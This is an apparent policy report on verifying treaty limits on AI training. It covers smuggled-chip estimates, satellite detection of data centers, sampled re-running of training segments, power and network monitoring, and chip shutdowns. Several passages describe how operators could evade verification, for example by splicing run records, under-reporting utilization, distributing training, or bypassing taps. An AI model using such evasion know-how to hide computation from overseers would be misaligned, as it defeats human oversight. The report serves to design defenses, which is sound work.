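The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, the study assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer and arrived at about 700,000 H100-equivalents for the whole period. The study combined the two estimates by drawing random values for every uncertain input many times and averaging the results, giving more weight to the estimate from named cases.

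The two medians are fairly close, but this is weaker support than it seems, because each estimate's range is so wide that the two could hardly have failed to overlap. Two earlier estimates, from the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk, are also similar, but ChinaTalk started from the Center's figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the Center's model. A more independent check would be to estimate how much compute Chinese developers must have, given the models they train and serve. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* sets out to compare such an estimate with a count of the supply.

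The formula from earlier shows what the smuggled chips could do. At 40% utilization for 100 days, the median stock performs

660,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

| | Low end | Median | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled H100-equivalents | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million |
| FLOP in 100 days | 1.0 × 10^27 | 2.3 × 10^27 | 5.5 × 10^27 |
| Runs of 10^26 FLOP | 10 | 23 | 55 |

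These are upper limits, since the chips are not all in one place. Some dealers told reporters of orders for 200 or 300 chips, and a buyer with 300 H100s would need about 26 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. But if the chips missing from Megaspeed, one of the big cases, all went to one customer, that customer could reach 10^26 FLOP in under four weeks.

Even at the low end of the estimate, enough chips are smuggled to defeat a compute threshold, which is a reason to doubt that export controls alone could enforce a limit on training. Inspections by the seller did not stop the smuggling either. Epoch AI counts as smuggled one order of 2,400 chips that was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation.

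Yet researchers with no official access could estimate how many chips leaked, with a range of error, from court documents, price lists and interviews with dealers. Nobody can do this for a state's stock of cyber weapons. One could estimate exploit sales by multiplying the number of brokers by their average sales, but that would be little help in working out how many copies exist or who has them. The error range for chips is wide and depends heavily on a guess about detection, but it still rules out some possibilities, such as a secret Chinese stock as large as Google's.

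Chips are also harder to track under export controls than they would be under a treaty. China never agreed to the controls, and selling the restricted chips is legal there, so investigators had to work almost entirely from outside the country. Under a treaty, China would have to declare its chips and let inspectors count them, and a Chinese dealer with unregistered stock would be breaking Chinese law. A government that chose to cheat would protect its dealers, but it would have to hide this from its own registry officials and data center staff as well as from foreign intelligence.

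Verification would be hardest at the start, when each side declared the chips it already had. China might declare 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents or 1.5 million, and Epoch AI's estimate could not rule out either figure. The difference is enough computing power for 41 training runs of 10^26 FLOP each in 100 days.

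## Finding data centers by their buildings, cooling and power use

Chips that a government leaves out of its declaration still need a lot of electricity to run. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW). Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which the operator has to remove from the building. Large data centers therefore need heavy electrical and cooling equipment, most of it outdoors, where satellites can photograph it without the owner's permission.

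States have accepted remote monitoring before. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), arms control treaties from SALT I to New START explicitly let each side monitor the other with its own satellites and other remote sensors, and barred the other side from interfering with them.

### What shows from outside

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory:

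- cooling equipment, which appears from above as rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof
- backup generators, usually diesel, in a row beside the building
- a substation, where power arrives from the grid

Substations in the United States usually look like gray slabs covered with boxes and cables. In China they are often inside a building, but they can still be identified by the cables coming out of it.

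The main hall is less distinctive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes it as a very large building with a flat, often pale roof. A similar building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. Some data centers also have gas turbines, which analysts can recognize by their round exhaust stacks.

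Government records provide some details that images don't show. American operators normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators because they pollute, and the permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough backup power to run the whole site, though less often at the largest data centers, so the generators' total capacity gives a rough idea of how much electricity the site will use. Many other governments publish much less.

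### From fans to chips

Epoch AI estimates a site's computing capacity from its cooling equipment in two steps:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the servers and network

IT power is the power the computers use, and the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from features such as the number and diameter of its fans, which it found to be good predictors after comparing the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, Epoch AI assumes that the site uses whatever its owner was buying about three months earlier.

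One building at Google's data center in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these, Epoch AI's model calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. This test is somewhat generous because Epoch AI had used the same figures to tune the model. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The estimates can be much worse if analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

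An error of a factor of 1.4 is tolerable for a treaty. Proposed limits on training are mostly ten or a hundred times apart, so an error this size would seldom put a site in the wrong category.

Images also show when a site starts operating. Epoch AI followed Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, from October 2023, when builders began clearing the land. By June 2025 the first building was finished, and colored streaks on its cooling fans showed they were turning. In March 2026 water vapor hung over the first building's cooling towers, but the second had no vapor and still had a crane over it. By August three buildings were running on a total of 170 MW.

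The first of them opened 20 months after land clearing began. The Federation of American Scientists gives 18 to 30 months as the usual time from concept to commissioning. A verifier who spots a new site early may therefore have more than a year to react, which is longer than the IAEA's planning allows for any nuclear material. The verifier gets no such warning if someone puts chips into an existing building, as operators of smaller data centers often do.

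The Federation's two case studies compare images with what companies had announced or promised. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. A satellite image from 18 days earlier showed that the builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. A treaty could work much like this local permit, with a numerical limit checked by counting from the air.

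### Searching for unannounced sites

Analysts already knew where to look for the data centers at Horinger, Ajman and Memphis. Horinger's builders had held an official ceremony. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images much better for following construction than for finding unknown data centers, because even a very large hall may look too ordinary to identify. Clouds can also block the view for long periods in some regions.

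Epoch AI usually starts with company announcements, news reports and social media, then turns to images. On December 3, 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. *How to Catch a GPU*, published in July, had put the share at 15%. Sites missing from the database are not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest data centers and on the United States, and it has been finding more as it works through the rest.

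Some of Epoch AI's finds suggest that a systematic search could work. Its researchers knew only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, so they looked for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with an Amazon data center in Indiana. While looking for one of Meta's sites in an Ohio business park, they came across new sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. But these searches covered only a county and a business park. Searching all of China or the United States would be a much bigger job, though intelligence agencies have better satellites and many more analysts.

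Searches are likely to miss two kinds of site. Data centers below 100 MW attract less attention, but Epoch AI warns that together they could hold a significant amount of compute. Amazon's standard design is hard to recognize because it has no obvious fans outside, yet one such building can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as equipment packs more power into the same space. Heat-sensing satellites may also help. One that the company SatVu launched in March 2026 can make out details 3.5 meters across, which the Federation thinks is probably enough to detect heat from data halls, chillers and substations.

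### How small a site satellites can find

Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory wrote *How to Catch a GPU* to find the size at which the measures in proposed AI agreements stop working. They divide enforcement into three problems: preventing violations at monitored facilities, bringing all new chips into such facilities, and finding existing undeclared chips.

They expect monitoring to work even if a violation takes few chips, because inspectors can check each chip individually and, as a last resort, cut power to the whole facility. Controls on new chips should also work, since governments could halt production at the handful of plants that matter. If very small amounts of compute became dangerous, a state might manage to build a secret chip factory, but the factory would still be easier to find than the data centers inspectors would then be looking for.

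Enforcement fails first at finding undeclared chips. Smaller sites are harder to find because they look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more ordinary buildings of that size. Yet the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare focus mostly on facilities that inspectors already monitor. Their comparison assesses only technical feasibility, and states might reject the monitoring and production controls long before reaching any technical limit.

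Their analysis considers three sizes of site:

| | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 100 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 10 MW | 1 MW | 0.1 MW |
| Typical cooling | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | Air-cooled chillers | Ordinary air-conditioning units |
| Data centers worldwide above this power | 335 to 1,325 | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | 10,000 to 30,000 |
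| Detectable from outside, if not hidden | Mostly | Doubtful | No |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs a building of about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building stands out. But a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has the same kind of chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container and has air conditioners like those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

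The data center counts come from a 2023 study that probably missed many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. They also leave out other buildings that a verifier could mistake for data centers. Electricity records help somewhat, because a data center uses nearly the same amount of power day and night, but so do aluminum smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137. Inspectors could realistically visit every candidate above 10 MW. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking all aluminum smelters to make sure that nobody has secretly converted one into a data center. At 0.1 MW, the candidates include a good share of the world's mid-size businesses, with millions in the United States alone. From outside, a verifier can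 learn little more about a site this small than about an office where people might be writing cyber weapons.

All this assumes that the owner doesn't try to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state would struggle to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, the largest site they cannot rule out, but they call this part of their analysis under-investigated and very uncertain.

Koopmanschap and Barten also acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis, which used Joshua Clymer's program for recognizing data centers in satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. But the sample included only four smaller ones, the largest of which used 3.2 MW, so the true limit could be well below 10 MW. They add that more effort, or the methods of intelligence agencies, might reveal smaller sites. But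 recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than finding one in a whole country, where even a low rate of false alarms would send inspectors to thousands of buildings that aren't data centers. This probably explains why the Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic about finding sites from scratch.

The limit also depends on how efficient the chips are. Satellites detect cooling equipment, and 10,000 H100-equivalents need 10 MW only if the chips are about as efficient as H100s. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW in 2028. At that ratio, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only 4.4 MW, less than half the power at which Clymer's program became reliable. At Horinger, which uses Huawei's less efficient chips, the same number of H100-equivalents needs 21 MW. So for now, a hidden site would be easier to find if it used Chinese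 chips, but smuggled or newer chips would reduce that advantage.

### Which treaty limits satellites could police

The formula for total FLOP shows how large a site a violator would need. At 40% utilization, a 100-day run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 290 H100-equivalents, and a run ten times larger needs ten times as many over the same period.

Four of the proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison set a limit. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop runs above 10^25. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would both ban runs above 10^27.

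| Size of run | H100-equivalents for 100 days | Power, with H100s | Proposed ban at this level | How to detect a secret run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.3 MW | Scher and colleagues | Chip tracking and inspectors |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 3 MW | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Chip tracking and inspectors, with some help from satellites |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW | None | Satellites, unless the site is well hidden |
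| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 290 MW | *A Narrow Path*; *Keep the Future Human* | Satellites |

Satellites could be the main way to police a ban on AI training runs above 10^27 FLOP. A violator would need a site about a quarter the size of the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, judging by the comparison with Horinger in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Using a smaller site would not help much, because one with 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, would take nearly eight years to finish the run.

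A ban at 10^26 FLOP is less secure, since the same small site could reach it in about 290 days. It would reach 10^25 in 29 days and 10^24 in three. If satellites find nothing, that is very weak evidence that a ban at either of those lower levels is being obeyed. Developers have already trained capable models with this little compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, an amount that about 1,200 H100-equivalents could perform in 100 days. Because the compute needed for a given capability falls every year, a treaty limit that can be checked by satellite at first may later have to be lowered to a level where that no longer works.

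*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, the proposals with the highest thresholds for a ban, have lower limits that would be hard to check by satellite. Both would require developers to register or get a license for training runs above 10^25 FLOP. They also limit processing speed, which can be converted into a number of chips without assuming how long a run lasts. *A Narrow Path* would ban speeds above 10^19 FLOP per second, equal to 10,000 H100-equivalents, and require a license above 10^17, equal to 100. *Keep the Future Human* applies its speed limits to running a model, and they are equal to 100,000 H100-equivalents for the ban and 1,000 for a license. A verifier would miss some unlicensed activity at these lower levels. That may be acceptable if the lower limits serve mainly as an early warning, because missing unlicensed activity matters much less than missing a violation of the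 ban.

The strictest proposal, from Scher and colleagues, depends least on satellites. It would require owners to keep any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would take about five years on 16 H100s. The difficulty is finding every group above the limit, so the proposal combines sales records, mandatory declarations and inspections with intelligence work.

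*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, by Akash Wasil and colleagues (2024), sorts methods into three groups: those that need little or no access to the suspected state, those that need its approval, and those that need rules about hardware. A ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP could rely mainly on satellites and other methods in the first group, but a ban at 10^24 would need the state's cooperation from the start.

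### Training at many small sites

These comparisons assume that a training run takes place at a single site. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that developers can increasingly spread training over many sites that might each be too small to require monitoring.

One response is to limit the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed. Scher and colleagues set the maximum at 1,280 gigabytes, the combined memory of 16 H100s, to prevent illegal distributed training. Barnett thinks a memory limit might be enough. If it were not, governments could require monitoring of smaller clusters, but inspectors would then have many more owners to deal with, and tracking would become more intrusive. Barnett also suggests having intelligence agencies look for illegal distributed training and asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, while admitting that a competent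 adversary might evade the providers. The agreement would also restrict research on distributed training.

Governments can also reduce the number of small sites they have to search. Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would move their chips into a manageable number of monitored facilities. They would still own the chips and could keep using them for permitted work, perhaps with subsidized electricity. Governments might also buy broken chips so that nobody could repair them and use them in secret. These measures would work best against companies and individuals. They would do little to stop a government from hiding its own chips, which is what a rival government would worry about most.

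To find a government's secret project, a verifier may need help from the people working on it. A data center needs researchers, operators, cooling technicians and equipment suppliers, and Scher and colleagues expect that even a carefully compartmentalized state project would involve enough people for someone to talk. National leaders could encourage people to report hidden chips by calling it a patriotic or humanitarian duty. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends secure and anonymous channels for whistleblowers. It also recommends that world leaders publicly declare that taking part in covert frontier development is a serious offense, even on a superior's orders. But legal protection at home does little for someone reporting their own government, so the channel would have to reach inspectors abroad, and the whistleblower might need refuge in another country.

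Human sources also become less useful as sites shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that small facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces in public records. A run spread over many sites might involve more people in total, but each could know very little about it.

Baker and colleagues suggest checking tips against satellite images and the records of companies that supply data center equipment, then inspecting the suspect site. They also suggest that inspectors check declared data centers for hidden rooms containing undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors inside a large data center would immediately recognize it by its racks and cooling equipment.

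## Checking what a declared data center is computing

Inspectors inside a building can confirm that it is a data center, but they can't see what it is computing, because the same racks can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. If an agreement permits large data centers but limits what they do, verifiers need some way to check the computation.

### Two goals and six layers

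Baker and colleagues divide the task into two goals. A verifier has to establish that a party's declared uses comply with the rules, and that the party has no large undeclared uses. A party could fail these checks in four ways. It could declare a forbidden use, describe a use falsely, run undeclared work on chips at a declared site, or run it at a hidden site. Verifiers can look for hidden sites using chip records, satellites and informants. The other three problems involve computing at declared sites, so verifiers have to check what the chips there are doing.

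A violator has to beat the verifier on only one of these and will choose the easiest. Even excellent checks on declared training runs therefore accomplish little if the operator can do another run without declaring it.

After a literature review and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. A full version of any one layer could in principle be enough on its own, so a cheater would have to evade all six.

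| Layer | What it observes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code and data on each chip, which the chip records and signs | Someone hacks the chip, or its maker hides a flaw in it |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips, servers or groups of servers | The data are encrypted, or move too fast to record in full |
| Power meters and other sensors | Physical signs of activity, to compare with the declared work | A hidden job fits inside the margin of error |
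| Whistleblower programs | Violations that staff choose to report | Only a few loyal people know |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff tell inspectors | Staff lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacked computers | The violator has good counterintelligence, or other parties cannot check the evidence |

The last three layers need little new technology. They depend on AI projects involving many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. But a secret project would probably use fewer people, and AI that does engineering work could reduce the number further. Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

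### Re-running a sample of the work

Repeating an entire training run would take as much compute as the original. Repeating a small random part is much cheaper, and an operator who cannot predict which part has a reason to do all of it honestly. Researchers proposed this in 2021 under the name proof-of-learning. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a version for checking scientists' training runs, which would work in much the same way under a treaty:

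1. The operator divides the run into segments, each with a fixed number of updates to the weights. For each segment it saves the weights and other settings at the start, a list of the training data used, and the weights at the end.
2. The operator commits to these records by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the records. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights.
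3. Only then does the inspector pick segments, using a random number that did not exist when the operator made the commitment.
4. The operator gives the records for those segments to a trusted cluster, a small group of computers secured so that both sides can rely on it. The cluster checks the records against the hash.
5. The cluster loads the starting weights and repeats the updates on the same data.
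6. It compares its final weights with the operator's. *SciCheck* measures the gap relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

Suppose a fraction f of the segments is false and the inspector samples n of them. Each sample misses the false segments with probability 1 − f, so

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

| Share of segments that are false | 30 samples | 300 samples | 3,000 samples |
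|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

If an operator misreports a fraction f of a run's segments, an inspector needs to recompute about 3/f randomly chosen segments for a 95% chance of including at least one misreported segment, however long the run. If 1% are misreported, that is about 300 segments. In a run of 10^26 FLOP divided into 100,000 equal segments, 300 segments contain 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s could repeat in about nine days at 40% utilization.

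These figures hold only if re-running a false segment always exposes it. If re-running exposes it only half the time, 300 samples have a 78% chance of catching a 1% violation.

Honest segments may fail as well. Chips that add the same numbers in a different order round them differently, and *OVIG* (2026) explains that this makes exact repetition difficult in training software built for speed. If one honest segment in a thousand fails the comparison, an inspector who takes 300 samples has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. At 300 samples a month, a false alarm within a year is almost certain. The inspector can loosen the comparison, but this makes cheating harder to detect.

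Better engineering can reduce the problem. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run that an auditor can replay exactly, one step at a time, on a single device. Its software fixes the order of the arithmetic and the training data, regardless of how many chips did the original work. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combine occasional re-runs with quick fingerprints of the model's behavior. They tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters (individual weights) and found that it added little overhead to training. They did not test it on the largest models, which have far more parameters, or against a government trying to defeat it.

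Baker and colleagues describe several ways to cheat. An operator could join the records of two different runs and present them as one. Only the segment at the join would be false, so an inspector who checked 300 of 100,000 segments at random would have a 0.3% chance of picking it. To catch this, the inspector could run a low-compute test on every segment, such as checking for sudden jumps in the weights. An operator could also write "training" code that copies finished weights out of the supposed data, and the trusted cluster would get the same result when it ran that code. To prevent this, the inspector could insist on random starting weights and a random data order, and check that the code has the structure of real training. Researchers have done only limited testing of these defenses, and a new kind of attack might still get through.

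Once the cluster has confirmed that a run is genuine, the inspector can calculate its FLOP from the code and data. Checking a rule about what a model can do requires testing the model itself, again without handing it over. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has demonstrated part of this with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. According to Lawfare, both sides could inspect the testing code beforehand. But they were cooperating, and Baker and colleagues think the security features of the chips used for such tests can probably be hacked.

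### Accounting for the rest of the chips' time

Re-running a computation can confirm what an operator declared about it, but the operator could leave other computations undeclared. Scher and Thiergart suggest that each data center's operator keep a record of what its chips do, let inspectors verify the entries, and then show that the chip-hours still unaccounted for are too few for a violation.

A lower limit requires a more complete record. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100-equivalents perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. To rule out a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP, the inspector has to account for at least 71% of the chips' time. The figure is 97% for a run of 10^25 FLOP and 99.7% for one of 10^24. At a site ten times larger, ruling out a run of 10^26 FLOP requires accounting for 97% of the chips' time, so a fixed limit becomes harder to check as data centers grow.

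The operator could claim that its declared work ran more slowly than it did. If it reports that its chips ran at 30% utilization when they reached 40%, the declared work took only three-quarters of the claimed time, which leaves enough time for about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP of other work. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume operators work efficiently, but this would make some honest, inefficient operators look suspicious. Inspectors could also estimate the number of operations from power use, or check whether the pattern of power use fits the declared job. None of these methods is exact. Utilization varies from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the chips and the software.

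Another method is to fill a machine's memory with random data, then request unpredictable pieces of it. If the machine returns them correctly and quickly enough, it has no room for a hidden model. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports first experiments with Nvidia H200 chips. It estimates that wiping a newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, mainly because disks are slow, or about 43 minutes without the disks. Frequent wipes would take away a lot of the operator's working time.

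### Monitoring inside and outside the chip

A chip that records its own activity can give the most detailed evidence. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner. A treaty would need chips that run only approved system software and sign their records with a protected key. Similar protections have a mixed record. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Fixing a hardware flaw usually means replacing the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

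Separate devices avoid much of this problem, because engineers can build them for security and fit them to existing chips. But a network tap on the connections between chips or servers could fill a one-terabyte drive in between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, so it would have to record only a sample of the data.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes tapping the slower links that carry prompts and answers in and out of groups of a few hundred chips. The taps would send the verifier only hashes of this traffic, and the operator would keep the original data. The verifier would later pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data so that computers inside the facility could re-run the computation. Stock exchanges already use taps to record their traffic, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without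 Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a secure tap. But this method suits inference better than training, in which far more chips exchange far more data. To monitor training, a verifier would need to put the taps around a much larger group of chips or tap the fastest links.

Power meters are simpler. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) measured the current drawn by a single H200 as it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. From five-second recordings, a classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. That figure is for ordinary jobs, and disguised ones are a harder test. The data for *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) include 59 training jobs that imitate inference or non-AI work, but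 that study relies on the chip's own readings, which Gargiulo notes an operator can fake.

One power meter for a whole site would be cheaper than one for every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a way to detect the regular rhythm of training in a site's total power use, but tests it on simulated data. Even if the method detected training perfectly, an inspector enforcing an agreement that allows some training would also need to know which model the chips are training and for how long.

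Inspectors could also limit how much data groups of chips can exchange, which would restrict training more than inference (running a trained model). During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a chatbot sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting perhaps 128 chips tightly together, with very little bandwidth to anything else. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in which such limits did separate training from inference, and Amodo has built a prototype. But training methods that need less communication are improving, so a limit that works now may not work for long.

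Inspectors and cameras cannot see what a chip is computing, but they can guard the chips and check that nobody has run a cable around a tap. Every technical method needs this kind of protection, because someone could otherwise disconnect or bypass the measuring equipment.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms. Those rated "near-term" need engineering but no basic research, while those rated as needing research and development have no working prototype.

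| Method | Rating in April 2026 | Tests and designs |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Usable now | Long experience in nuclear inspections |
| Power metering | Usable now for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI | Simulated data for whole sites |
| Classifying jobs | Usable now with cooperative operators, near-term against evasion | 97% accuracy on one H200 |
| Re-running committed training | Needs research and development | Models of up to 2 billion parameters |
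| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development | Existing counters, which are not secure enough |
| Network taps with hashing | No separate rating | Schematic designs |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. According to one estimate in the paper, chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Re-running has advanced since April and could probably be ready sooner, because it needs no new AI chips.

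### A data center both sides can trust

Re-running a computation requires computers that neither side can manipulate. The inspector must be sure that the computers give the true result, and the operator must be sure that they don't leak its model. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspector supply and run the computers in a room whose exits the operator controls. The operator would block radio signals, search people as they left, and let out only a small amount of information, such as "pass" or "fail".

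In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) also propose a plan centered on a jointly verified data center. States would install simple monitoring hardware in ordinary data centers, and the joint facility would check sensitive records without revealing them. They think that with serious effort, states could verify rules on AI development and use in data centers "within a few years". They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss and that algorithms may improve rapidly.

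Harack and colleagues find that many agreements could be verified with existing hardware, but these are mostly agreements to cooperate. States could already verify that they were pooling resources for a common project. They could also share chips or knowledge about AI risks, if they could tolerate some risk of misuse. The researchers judge that rules on what data centers compute were not verifiable in 2025 but would be after five years of serious work. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then. Their findings suggest that limits on AI computation can become verifiable, but not that states could rely on such limits immediately.

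Cankaya doubts that rivals will ever trust the same advanced chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip in ways that are almost invisible even under an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Cankaya proposes installing three small clusters from separate suppliers, one trusted by each of the two sides and one by a third party. All three would do the same calculation, and results would leave the facility only if all three matched. The only parts both sides would have to trust are simple ones they could inspect, such as glass splitters that copy a light signal.

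This avoids the need for a shared chip, but the clusters would have to produce identical results on different hardware. A mismatch could mean cheating, sabotage or a fault, so the parties would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate. Cankaya hopes to install such a system within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1% of the cost of the monitored hardware. These are targets from a working draft still open to correction by experts, so they are weak evidence of how long states would need.

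### Switching the chips off

States that want a limit before these tools are ready could switch chips off instead. The treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues would require this for any chips whose activity inspectors could not verify, with continuous checks that the chips stayed off.

Inspectors can verify a shutdown with a power meter, cameras and seals, without examining a model, re-running a calculation or trusting the chips. Since 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, a site drawing 1 MW has enough power to run fewer than 800 of them. Scher and Thiergart argue more broadly that physical access can often replace technology that does not yet exist. Seven of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* rely on inspectors inside data centers, while only three include re-running calculations.

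Shutting chips down also stops them from doing permitted work. Shutdown therefore suits a temporary pause, or surplus chips that nobody can account for, better than a lasting agreement that allows commercial AI. The more sophisticated methods are valuable mainly because they would let most of a data center keep running, which would make states more willing to accept a limit. How willing states are also depends on how much the inspections reveal.

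### Why a cyber unit cannot offer the same checks

The weights at the end of a training segment follow from the starting weights, the data and the code, so inspectors can check them by repeating the calculation. They could not check a cyber unit this way, even if a state declared it and opened its offices. An analyst who finds a flaw in a program by studying it leaves no calculation to repeat, and redoing the declared work would not show that the analyst had found nothing else.

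Accounting for the unit's computers would not help much, because a violation uses so little of their time. A forbidden training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so an inspector can miss a few percent of a site's activity and still rule out a large run. An exploit, however, fits in a small file. If an attacker sends it in one message among a million, an inspector who checks 300 at random has a 0.03% chance of picking that message, and may not recognize the exploit in it. Turning off the unit's computers would also achieve little, because someone with a copy of the file could use it from a laptop.

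## What inspections would reveal, and whether states would accept them

Even an effective inspection method is useless if governments refuse it. Inspectors who can confirm that a site obeys a limit will also learn other information there that a rival government can exploit. This problem affects limits on both cyber weapons and AI, but the secrets at risk are different.

### Transparency and security

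Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals seldom agree to build fewer arms, even though arms races are expensive and both sides would be better off with such a deal. They think the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, cannot be the whole story. A state can always prove its compliance by giving the other side enough access, so something must deter states from offering that access.

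In their model, one state might secretly arm while another watches. Leaving out a discount for future payoffs, a deal can hold only if

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that secret arming succeeds within a given period, and d is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together gain from the deal, G is what the new weapons would be worth to the cheater, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. With made-up values of p = 0.1, S = 10, G = 30 and k = 1, monitoring has to detect at least 11% of attempts. If the weapons are worth twice as much, it has to detect at least 44%.

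The temptation to cheat therefore sets a minimum level of access for inspectors. Access also has a maximum, because inspectors may learn so much that their own government would rather attack or build more weapons than keep the deal. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible. In the model, states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed only compliance, however tempting it was to cheat.

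States can limit weapons without intrusive inspections when they can monitor each other from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships, which spies could track, but not their armies or air forces. Broader limits would have required inspections, which Britain resisted because it feared exposing its military weaknesses, and which France insisted on to be sure that Germany stayed weaker.

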